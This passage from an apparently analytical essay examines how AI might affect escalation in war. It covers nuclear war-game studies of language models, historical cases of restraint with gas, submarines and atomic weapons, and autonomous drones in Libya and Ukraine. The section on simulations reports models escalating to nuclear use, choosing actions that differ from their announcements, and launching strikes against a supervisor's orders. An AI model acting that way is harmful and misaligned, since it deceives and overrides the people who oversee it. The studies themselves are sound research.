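Speed may also matter less between countries that can retaliate after a surprise attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on this ability. A leader whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and check whether a warning is real. The article also predicts that people will become less likely to trust AI uncritically as they gain experience with it, which suggests the first years of use could be the most dangerous.

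### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can use language models to test how actual AI systems respond to force, at least in a game. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models by having copies of each control eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some extent, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and nuclear attacks occurred in rare cases.

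Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

The widely reported 95% figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

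At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once deliberately and twice because an accident escalated choices that were already extreme. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. In terms of the simple model above, k was often greater than 1.

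The 95% figure is the share of games in which the models used nuclear weapons at least once. Each game involved about 31 decisions, so the models could have chosen nuclear weapons in a much smaller share of decisions. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would give a 47% chance of at least one use in 31 independent decisions.

In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with different countries as the decision-maker. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that were either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across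 models.

The number of decisions therefore explains much of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it. Payne's models faced an opponent that kept responding. His instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which may have caused some of the recklessness. The studies also used mostly different models.

### Desperation in the simulations

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of those with a deadline. Payne concluded that its training had produced a form of restraint that gave way when waiting meant certain defeat. The model's behavior resembles that of the leader in the earlier calculation who takes extreme risks only when about to lose. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed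 in other ways, including threats to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent varied how well the war was going and the language of the prompt. The table gives the launch rates for five of the models on English prompts, with 30 runs per figure.

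| Model | Losing | Even | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus launched almost only when it was losing, which fits the view that desperation weakens restraint. GPT-5.2 launched every time, and Claude Haiku launched more often in an even game than in a losing one. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game and mentioned no civilian deaths, so it gave the models little reason not to launch.

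Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of higher stakes more directly by adding two sentences to the same scenarios. One said that the country's survival was in danger, and the other raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. With both added, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use significantly more often, by between four and eight percentage points. The other five showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the suggestion of a strike could have caused the increase, rather than the higher stakes.

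All these results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and on chance. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

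None of these studies measures how likely a real regional war is to widen. Jensen and colleagues did not test human advisers or officials using a model, though they cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Leaders are unlikely to hand a nuclear launch decision to a language model, for reasons already given. The more realistic danger is that a model drafts the list of options and includes nuclear threats so routinely that officials come to see them as ordinary.

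### Whether AI could help contain a crisis

Kempkey and colleagues expect advances in AI to make great-power involvement and escalation more likely. They are less sure that AI will weaken de-escalation. Because the terms are multiplied, small changes to several of them can produce a larger change in the result. In the earlier example, the 5% chance of widening came from 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4. If AI increased all three numbers by a fifth, the chance would rise to 8.6%, and if AI reduced them all by a fifth, it would fall to 2.6%.

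AI could plausibly reduce these risks. Better analysis of satellite images could show that a feared attack is only an exercise. Digital labels that record where a picture came from could expose a fake before a government reacts to it. Such labels would already be useful, since AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. AI translation and analysis might also help officials from two governments understand each other more quickly over a direct line.

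Some of these benefits require both sides to trust the same evidence, which is difficult in a war. If an American system concludes that a video of a Chinese attack is fake, Chinese officials can repeat that finding to their own public, but they may not believe the same system when it clears the United States. A forged video, however, can do harm even if only one side believes it.

Governments could also use simulations to rehearse a crisis and look for ways out of it. Payne considers them a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers check them against human behaviour. But his models' predictions were worst when accuracy mattered most. In one game with a deadline, Gemini's output raised the possibility that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. Gemini still predicted only another threat, and the opponent struck that turn.

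## What states did with feared weapons in earlier wars

Governments have had to make the choice that these simulations imitate, sometimes while facing defeat. They had to decide whether to use poison gas, submarines that could sink merchant ships without warning, bombers that could reach cities and, from 1945, nuclear weapons. If higher stakes wear down restraint, the governments with the most to lose should have used these weapons; otherwise, they should have held back.

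States used feared weapons in some wars and withheld them in others. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 because its leaders expected to lose a long war, yet it left its poison gas unused in 1945 even as the state collapsed. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan when it was already winning, but did not use them in Korea when its army was retreating.

Political scientists have offered desperation as one explanation for why states attack civilians in war. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied the question using statistics on wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He found that long wars of attrition make governments anxious to win and to reduce their own losses, and so more willing to attack enemy civilians. Governments that plan to annex territory are also more likely to attack civilians, because they want the inhabitants gone.

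The most familiar explanation for restraint in using a weapon is fear of retaliation in kind. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) argued instead that each armed service has a culture of shared beliefs about the right way to fight, and that a limit on a weapon breaks down when the weapon suits those beliefs. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald put more weight on taboos, which make a weapon unacceptable even where it would be useful.

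### Gas and submarines in the First World War

By early 1915 the German army was stuck in trenches in France and Belgium, though it was not close to defeat. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed breaking through by releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it over the enemy. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, approved a trial. On 22 April, near Ypres, the gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the German generals had doubted that it would work and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

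An international declaration of 1899 had banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, but Germany evaded its wording by releasing gas from cylinders. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that Germany also denied that gas was especially cruel, pointing out that artillery blew soldiers to bits. Britain retaliated within months, releasing chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and some of it drifted back over British troops. Both armies kept using gas even though it sometimes harmed their own side. They replaced the cylinders with shells, and by 1918 gas was a routine part of a bombardment.

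Germany took a far larger risk with its submarines. Under the rules, a submarine had to stop a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. In an unrestricted campaign, submarines would sink ships around Britain without warning, including American ones. On 22 December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the admiralty staff, told Field Marshal Hindenburg in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* that such a campaign would force Britain to ask for peace in five months.

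He reasoned as follows. About 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including some 3 million tons from neutral countries. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and would scare away two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million. The loss would be

(3 + 1.2) / 10.75 = 39%

The English translation has traffic falling "to" 39%, but Holtzendorff must have meant *by* 39%, because he later describes Britain trying to live on about three-fifths of its traffic. Keeping to the rules would cut traffic by only about 18%, which he thought Britain would endure. A bad world harvest made the timing urgent, because Britain would have to fetch grain from as far as Australia, and the longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. He wanted to start by 1 February and have peace by 1 August.

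Holtzendorff wrote that Germany should do everything it could to avoid war with the United States, but argued that American entry would hardly matter because there were too few ships to carry American troops and money could not replace lost shipping. He concluded that Germany must risk a break with the United States, "for no other choice remains to us". *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, a history of the campaign, describes his promise as success by slide rule. Holtzendorff calculated shipping to the nearest quarter of a million tons but gave no figure for the chance that Britain would fight on.

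The Kaiser approved the campaign in January 1917 despite his chancellor's doubts. According to the John Quincy Adams Society's *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader* (2026), Germany's leaders knew they might bring the United States into the war, but many thought American entry would not matter once Britain was out of the war. In the first five months the submarines sank slightly more than Holtzendorff had promised. But Britain organised convoys, rationed food and kept most neutral ships sailing. The United States declared war in April, and about two million American soldiers reached France before Germany lost.

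A gamble like this can make sense even to people who doubt the forecast. Suppose Germany's leaders saw a 20% chance of a tolerable peace without the campaign, and no chance if the campaign brought in the United States and failed to defeat Britain. Launching it would then have made sense if they thought it had more than a 20% chance of success, far below the certainty Holtzendorff promised.

Germany's leaders were desperate partly because they were probably too pessimistic about how the war would go without the submarine campaign. Revolution broke out in Russia less than six weeks after the campaign began, and within a year Russia had left the war. If waiting would have given Germany a 50% chance of a tolerable peace, the campaign needed a better than even chance of success to be worth launching.

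### From city bombing to the atomic bomb

Between the world wars, governments singled out three methods of war as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. Britain and Germany both wanted to keep limits on all three when they went to war in September 1939. The limit on submarines lasted about a month and the limit on bombing cities about a year, while the limit on gas lasted until the end of the war.

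The first breach came on the day Britain declared war. Hitler had ordered his submarines to follow the rules because he remembered what had happened in 1917, but a young captain torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. The evening was clear, and he was close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Legro attributes the attack to the submarine service's training, which taught men to attack trade aggressively but hardly taught them to tell ships apart.

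The Royal Navy despised that kind of warfare. In December a British submarine had the German liner *Bremen* in range and surfaced to order a search, as international law required, but a German aircraft drove it off. Neither country was desperate, so desperation cannot explain why one captain fired and the other did not.

Bombing followed a similar pattern. British aircraft attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly without permission, and the British government approved an offensive against Germany a few days later. Germany did not respond in kind. Its air force was mainly supporting the army's conquest of France, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had acted rashly. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and bombed the city instead, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day.

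Legro recounts that Churchill may have known the raid on London was accidental, and that he had already asked in July whether Britain could bomb Berlin from 1 September. The Royal Air Force had taught its officers for twenty years that bombing could break an enemy's will. Hugh Trenchard, who led it after the First World War, claimed that the effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1.

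Legro argues that differences in the stakes cannot explain any of this, because all his cases come from the same war. This argument is good for comparing Britain's use of bombs with its non-use of gas, since the same government faced the same danger, but weaker for comparing Britain with Germany. Germany was winning in May 1940. In July, Churchill said he saw no way to win without devastating air attacks, and in August Britain expected an invasion. The air force's culture explains why Britain had the option of bombing ready, but Churchill may have used it out of desperation. Fear of retaliation did not stop him, although German bombing later killed about 40,000 British civilians in nine months.

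The bombing of cities escalated gradually. A British review of photographs in 1941 found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The government could have given up night bombing as too inaccurate, but early in 1942 it chose to aim at whole cities instead. In March 1945, American incendiary bombs killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

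American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient way to do what they were already doing. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) describes the bomb's use as almost a non-decision. Officials had long assumed that they would use it once it was ready, and anyone who objected had to make the case against it. Secretary of War Henry Stimson later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. Price and Tannenwald add that conventional bombing intensified after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that officials discussed dropping a third atomic bomb in late August.

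The United States was winning the war in 1945. Japan could not defeat it or retaliate in kind, and the main stake for the United States was how many more of its soldiers would die before Japan surrendered. Downes's theory allows for this because it includes the wish to save lives on one's own side. But the case does not fit the claim that leaders take their most extreme measures when they are losing. Under the earlier decision rule, even a modest gain was enough to justify using the atomic bomb, because it carried almost no risk of catastrophe for the United States. A winning government may deploy a dangerous AI system for the same reason if its engineers wrongly assure it that the system endangers only the enemy.

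### Why gas stayed in storage

In the Second World War, the main European powers never used gas against each other as a deliberate policy, even when the stakes were extremely high, as they were for the Soviet Union in 1941 and Germany in 1945. Before the war, many officers had expected armies to use more gas than they had in the First World War. A surprise gas attack would give the attacker a large advantage, so each side had a reason to strike first.

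Germany and the Allies both had incidents they could have used to justify gas warfare in the Second World War. In Poland in 1939, mustard gas used by Polish forces defending a bridge killed several German soldiers, but the German command decided that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread over the harbour and town, but the Allies censored the news rather than use it to justify retaliation. When a German shell released gas from an Allied depot at Anzio, the Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

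Price and Tannenwald report that historians largely agree on three reasons why states did not use gas: each side threatened to retaliate, the public and officials abhorred it, and armed forces were not ready to fight with it. All three are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

Abhorrence of gas cannot have been the deciding reason Hitler did not use it against Britain and the United States, because his regime murdered more than a million people with gas in its camps. Those victims could not retaliate, but Britain and the United States could have dropped gas on German cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too, and this mistake may have helped to deter Germany.

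Legro points to armies' dislike of gas. German officers wanted fast, mobile campaigns, and gas slowed an advance and clogged supply lines. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it. When Churchill's planners considered gas in 1944, the air force did not want to give up bomber space for a weapon it trusted less than high explosive and incendiaries.

Germany did not use gas against the Normandy landings of June 1944, although their success put the regime's survival in doubt. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have cost the Allies their foothold. Normandy is a better test of whether restraint can survive the highest stakes than Germany's collapse in 1945. As the Allies closed in that year, the German army gave its gas stocks priority for scarce transport, so that no accident could give the enemy a pretext,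 but by then gas could hardly have changed the outcome.

Two details weaken the evidence further. In 1940, Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, so its restraint might not have survived an invasion. According to one historian whom Legro cites, Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war, only for his subordinates to ignore him. If so, his subordinates' restraint prevented the attacks, and a command system that carried out orders automatically would have removed that protection.

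Governments feared retaliation with gas much more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which killed far more civilians. Price and Tannenwald argue that this was because the taboo had already marked gas as a special threshold. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a compatible explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). "No gas" is a simple limit that enemies can agree on without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves them to work out how much, where and against whom. The limit on bombing left similar questions open, because it allowed attacks on factories and railways, which were often in cities.

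The fear of gas came partly from exaggeration. After the First World War, according to Price and Tannenwald, the American and British chemical industries and gas-warfare lobbies exaggerated what new gases could do in order to win tariffs and save military departments. Their opponents repeated these frightening claims, which led to renewed efforts to ban gas, even though troops can protect themselves against it better than against many other weapons.

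### Gas against enemies who could not reply

Armies did use gas in the same period against enemies who had little means of retaliating. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s.

Iraq started its war with Iran in 1980, but by 1982 Iranian forces had crossed into Iraq and Saddam Hussein's government was at risk of falling. Iran had more people to send into battle and attacked with massed infantry, and Iraq used gas against these attacks. Iran could do little to retaliate in kind, and foreign governments, many of which feared an Iranian victory, did little to punish Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of Iraq's own citizens. Gas helped Iraq recover lost territory that spring, and the war ended in August.

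Its enemies' inability to retaliate explains Iraq's use of gas better than desperation does. Desperation fits the beginning of this campaign well, but Iraq kept using gas after the war had turned in its favour. In 1991 Iraq still had chemical weapons and was losing badly to an American-led coalition, yet it did not use them against an enemy that could destroy Saddam. The comparison isn't perfect, because the coalition stopped short of Baghdad and Saddam could expect to survive a defeat.

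Although Iraq used gas in its war with Iran, the taboo affected how it behaved in public. Its government denied using gas until the last year of the war, then claimed a right to defend its homeland while still endorsing the general ban. In the BackStory radio interview *Rules of Engagement*, Price contrasts this with the First World War, when some people openly defended gas. He thinks Iraq's denials helped confirm that using gas was aberrant, which may have strengthened the norm.

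States have also held back when they did not fear retaliation in kind. Japan could not have answered an American gas attack in 1945, and gas would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels, but American troops used flamethrowers instead. Roosevelt had publicly promised not to use gas first. Price and Tannenwald count American restraint among many such cases. Other examples are the French war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

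### Nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam

President Truman and his advisers repeatedly discussed using atomic weapons in the first year of the Korean War, but decided against it. Their restraint is more surprising than it now seems. In November 1950, only five years after Hiroshima, a Chinese offensive threatened the American-led army with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949 but had little ability to attack the United States.

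The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons for not using the atomic bomb in Korea. The stockpile was small and they might need it in Europe, Korea offered few good targets, and an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald argues that these reasons did not settle the matter, because other generals thought there were suitable targets. A State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman implied at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

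Some officials also had moral objections. Dean Rusk, then responsible for East Asia at the State Department, recalled decades later that destroying Chinese cities would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations to come". The taboo against nuclear weapons was much stronger by then, and he may have remembered himself as more principled than he was. Tannenwald claims only that political and moral factors may have been critical.

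By the Vietnam War, she argues, officials largely took the nuclear taboo for granted. The United States dropped conventional bombs equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs but hardly considered using nuclear ones. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its Soviet and Chinese backers both did by the height of the war, so fear of a wider conflict is another possible explanation for American restraint. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that the taboo almost certainly exists but doubts that it could prevent nuclear use on its own, and puts more weight on national interest and domestic politics.

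Neither war tested what a government would do to survive. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge the common objection that the United States never faced such a test, and reply that its leaders did consider using nuclear weapons when lesser interests were at stake. That supports their claim that attitudes changed over time, but it does not show whether the nuclear taboo would hold in a war for national survival.

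The taboo may even contain an exception for wars that threaten a state's survival, which would make it weakest in the kind of war that matters most here. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea, called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or to ensure the survival of the homeland. In April 1951 he received authority to use atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use generally unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

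### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

The cases so far involved weapons that mainly endangered the enemy, or at worst provoked retaliation. Scientists developing the atomic bomb had to consider whether the weapon itself might kill everyone.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The scientists checked the calculation again before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues did not complete the formal report until 1946. They found no real danger but wanted further work because the argument was complicated and good experimental data were lacking.

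Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed the story and said that nobody had worked with such a probability. If Compton did have that limit, he was far more cautious than the decision rule would have required. Suppose the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by ten percentage points. A threshold of three in a million then implies that the end of the world was about 33,000 times as bad as defeat. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, defeat by Nazi Germany would be equivalent to about 70,000 deaths, which is far too few.

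Compton's story is some evidence that people treat the risk of killing everyone differently from other military risks. Even Hitler may have done so. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the planet into a glowing star. Speer's memoirs are often self-serving, but he had little to gain from inventing this detail.

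The decision to go ahead with the test is less reassuring. Scientists had begun the project because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the test. A small group of physicists judged the risk in secret on behalf of the whole world. They were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but specialists in the same field later made a serious error. They assumed that one form of lithium in an American hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, and in the Castle Bravo test of 1954 the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million.

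The scientists in this case accepted a risk that they considered negligible, not a known 10% risk of catastrophe. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether desperate leaders would accept a large risk, and stronger evidence about who would estimate it. Physicists could also use the laws of nuclear fusion to calculate a limit on the danger. Nobody has a comparable calculation for an AI agent with access to military networks.

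### Launch authority without the leader

Leaders have sometimes let others make the gravest decisions. In 1957, President Eisenhower approved a policy that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces came under attack and there was no time or no way to reach the president. The commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. Eisenhower's successors kept versions of the arrangement.

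Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to military commanders in peacetime, because a Soviet surprise attack might kill the president and cut off the armed forces before anyone could order a response. He accepted the risk that a commander might misread an accident or a local clash and start a nuclear war, in order to reduce the risk that the Soviet Union would escape retaliation. The public did not learn the details until decades later.

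The Soviet Union faced the same problem and went further with automation. Its Perimeter system, the "dead hand", entered service in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

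Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, which supports the view that governments hesitate to leave a nuclear launch entirely to a machine. But a machine still helped determine when the final decision passed to junior officers, who would have had little information and perhaps minutes to live. One of the system's developers defended it as a way to make leaders less hasty, since a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was false.

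The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack. Its main value was to reassure Soviet leaders, and a secret AI system could appeal to a government for the same reason. Both superpowers delegated authority while preparing for a war that never happened, although Soviet leaders were to activate Perimeter only if they thought war was imminent.

### Which explanation fits which case

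| Case | Stakes for the state that decided | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Decision | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | A stalemate | Yes, within months | Used | Desperation to end the stalemate, but weakly |
| Submarines, 1917 | Expected defeat in a long war | Not to the same extent | Used | Desperation |
| City bombing, 1940 | Britain's survival | Yes | Used | Culture and desperation |
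| Atomic bombs, 1945 | More American deaths | No | Used | No taboo yet and no retaliation |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Survival, for several states | Yes | Not used | Retaliation and culture |
| Iraqi gas, 1980s | The regime's survival | Barely | Used | Desperation and no retaliation |
| Korea and Vietnam | Defeat abroad | Not directly | Not used | Taboo, with military doubts in Korea |
| Atmosphere, 1945 | Falling after Germany's surrender | Irrelevant | Tested | None: scientists judged the risk negligible |
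| Nuclear delegation | Survival if attacked | Yes | Authority delegated | Fear of being unable to retaliate |

Legro compared four theories across seven situations from the Second World War. His own theory, based on culture, correctly predicted all seven, while none of the others predicted more than three. But he selected the situations and decided what each theory predicted. He was also studying accidents and how governments responded to them, not deliberate choices to break a limit. His theory has trouble explaining 1915, when an army that was sceptical of gas used it anyway.

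Desperation is the explanation with the broadest statistical support, because Downes examined nearly two centuries of wars. But he studied attacks on civilians, most of which involve no weapon that could destroy the attacker too. In a later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that democracies are especially likely to target civilians in desperate circumstances. He attributes American restraint in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 to quick victories over much weaker opponents, and thinks it might not last against a stronger one. A state's restraint in small wars may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct in a great-power war.

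The cases fit the claim that governments with a lot to lose are more likely to use a feared weapon if they think it will work and the enemy cannot punish them for it. Germany believed both things about its submarines in 1917. In 1944 it had a gas weapon that might well have worked, but its cities were open to retaliation. The cases don't support the broader claim that states steadily lose restraint as the stakes rise.

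This conclusion rests on very few cases, all famous, which writers choose because something dramatic happened or notably did not. A weapon that a government quietly rejected may have left no record. Most of the usable archives are American, British or German, and four of the cases come from the Second World War and involve some of the same people. Explanations can be combined so freely that a determined reader could make almost any theory fit.

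### How AI differs from these weapons

Autonomous attacks are harder to identify than gas attacks, but even gas attacks could be hard to confirm. In 1941, German officers received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and dismissed nearly all of them for lack of evidence, although twelve of their soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Such uncertainty can help contain an accident, because a government that wants to avoid escalation can more easily ignore an attack its public never hears about.

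Legro's work suggests that a government's response to such an accident would depend on what its armed forces already wanted. Officers who distrust autonomous weapons will tend to accept that an enemy's machine malfunctioned, while those who have spent years trying to get such weapons into service may treat the malfunction as proof that the enemy has abandoned its limits. The American military recently decided to measure the speed of its AI deployments, which is a reason to expect the second response there.

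Use can also grow gradually, which makes most military AI more like bombing than gas. When an army hands control to machines step by step, no single change is obviously the first use of a forbidden weapon. Automatic nuclear retaliation is an exception, because giving a machine the authority to launch is a step that everyone can identify.

Tannenwald notes that a taboo on one weapon can make others seem acceptable by comparison. Governments that loudly reject AI control of nuclear launches could therefore find it easier to justify using autonomous cyber agents or supervising drones less.

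Gradual change also affects who has a say. The Kaiser had to overrule his chancellor to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, and Truman's advisers had to argue about using atomic weapons in Korea, so people with doubts had a chance to raise them. If an army gives an AI agent one more permission every few months, doubters may never get that chance.

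## Autonomous weapons in the wars of 2020 to 2026

Armies have been making these choices about AI itself since 2020, which provides some direct evidence of how armies behave. Much of that evidence comes from weapon makers, enemy officials and unnamed officers, who may all have reasons to exaggerate or play down what the machines did.

Military writers usually describe human control by a person's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a system with a human in the loop attacks only when a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises the attack, watches it or can intervene. Systems of the last two kinds are both autonomous, because no person authorises their attacks.

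In terminal autonomy, which is more limited, a pilot chooses a target, such as a tank, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. Because a person chose the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

### Libya in 2020

In March 2021 the UN expert panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described an offensive that the Tripoli government's forces had launched a year earlier, in which drones hunted the retreating troops of the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that circles over an area, then dives at a target and explodes. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers around the world reported that an autonomous robot had killed for the first time.

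The panel described no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, later insisted that an operator has to approve each attack, although it had advertised the drone's autonomous features. The panel was documenting breaches of an embargo, and whether delivering the drones was a breach hardly depended on which mode they flew in.

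Even if the newspapers were right, the case would provide little evidence about the effects of desperation. The Tripoli government had come close to losing its capital, but its forces were advancing by the time of the reported attacks.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Drones cause 70–80% of the casualties on both sides in Ukraine, according to Shekhovtsov's *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. Shekhovtsov considers jamming the main reason the technology has developed so quickly.

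Jamming can make an autonomous drone worth using even if it is less accurate than a remote pilot with a working radio link. Suppose the pilot hits the target 80% of the time when the link holds, and a drone that steers itself on the final approach hits 50% of the time with or without a link. If jamming cuts a quarter of the links, the pilot's hit rate drops to 60%, still above the self-steering drone's 50%. If it cuts three quarters of them, the pilot's hit rate drops to 20%, and the self-steering drone becomes the better choice.

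The price of onboard computers also affects whether an army gains by replacing its drone pilots. The Cipher Brief puts the cheapest attack drones at about $400 each. As an illustration with invented hit rates, a hit under heavy jamming might take an average of five piloted drones or two drones with onboard computers. The piloted hit would cost $2,000. The computer-guided hit would cost $1,400 with $300 computers but $4,800 with $2,000 computers, in which case the army would do better to keep its pilots. The calculation does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the war. In the earlier decision rule, jamming raises the advantage d but does not change the cost of defeat.

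The range of the jamming affects what kind of autonomy an army needs. If the link fails 300 metres from a tank, the pilot has already chosen the tank, and terminal autonomy is enough. If it fails five kilometres away, the pilot never sees the tank, and the drone has to choose its own target unless someone has given it coordinates. Better jamming therefore pushes both armies from terminal autonomy towards full autonomy. They can instead steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which unspools behind it and cannot be jammed but limits its range.

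Terminal autonomy is already common. Full autonomy was still rare in 2026, at least in attacks on people. Pilots still flew most drones in June, when the two armies were launching thousands a day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026). Claims about what a drone can do are easier to find than evidence of how armies use it:

- Ukraine's Saker Scout can find and strike 47 preset categories of equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The newspaper adds that Russia is thought to use its Lancet drones autonomously, though nobody outside is sure how much its operators do.
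- Ukrainian military intelligence found Nvidia computers in Russia's Shahed-type drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* describes functions that the computers could provide, such as recognising targets, but not a strike that depended on them.
- AI-guided drones were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off their pilots, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

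Ukraine has taken autonomy furthest in air defence, where the target is usually another machine. The Cipher Brief describes an interceptor drone, Octopus, that can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. When dozens arrive at once, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Ukraine's defence ministry says another system automates 95% of an interception, but Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* explains that the operator still selects the target and authorises the attack.

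### The test near Bakhmut

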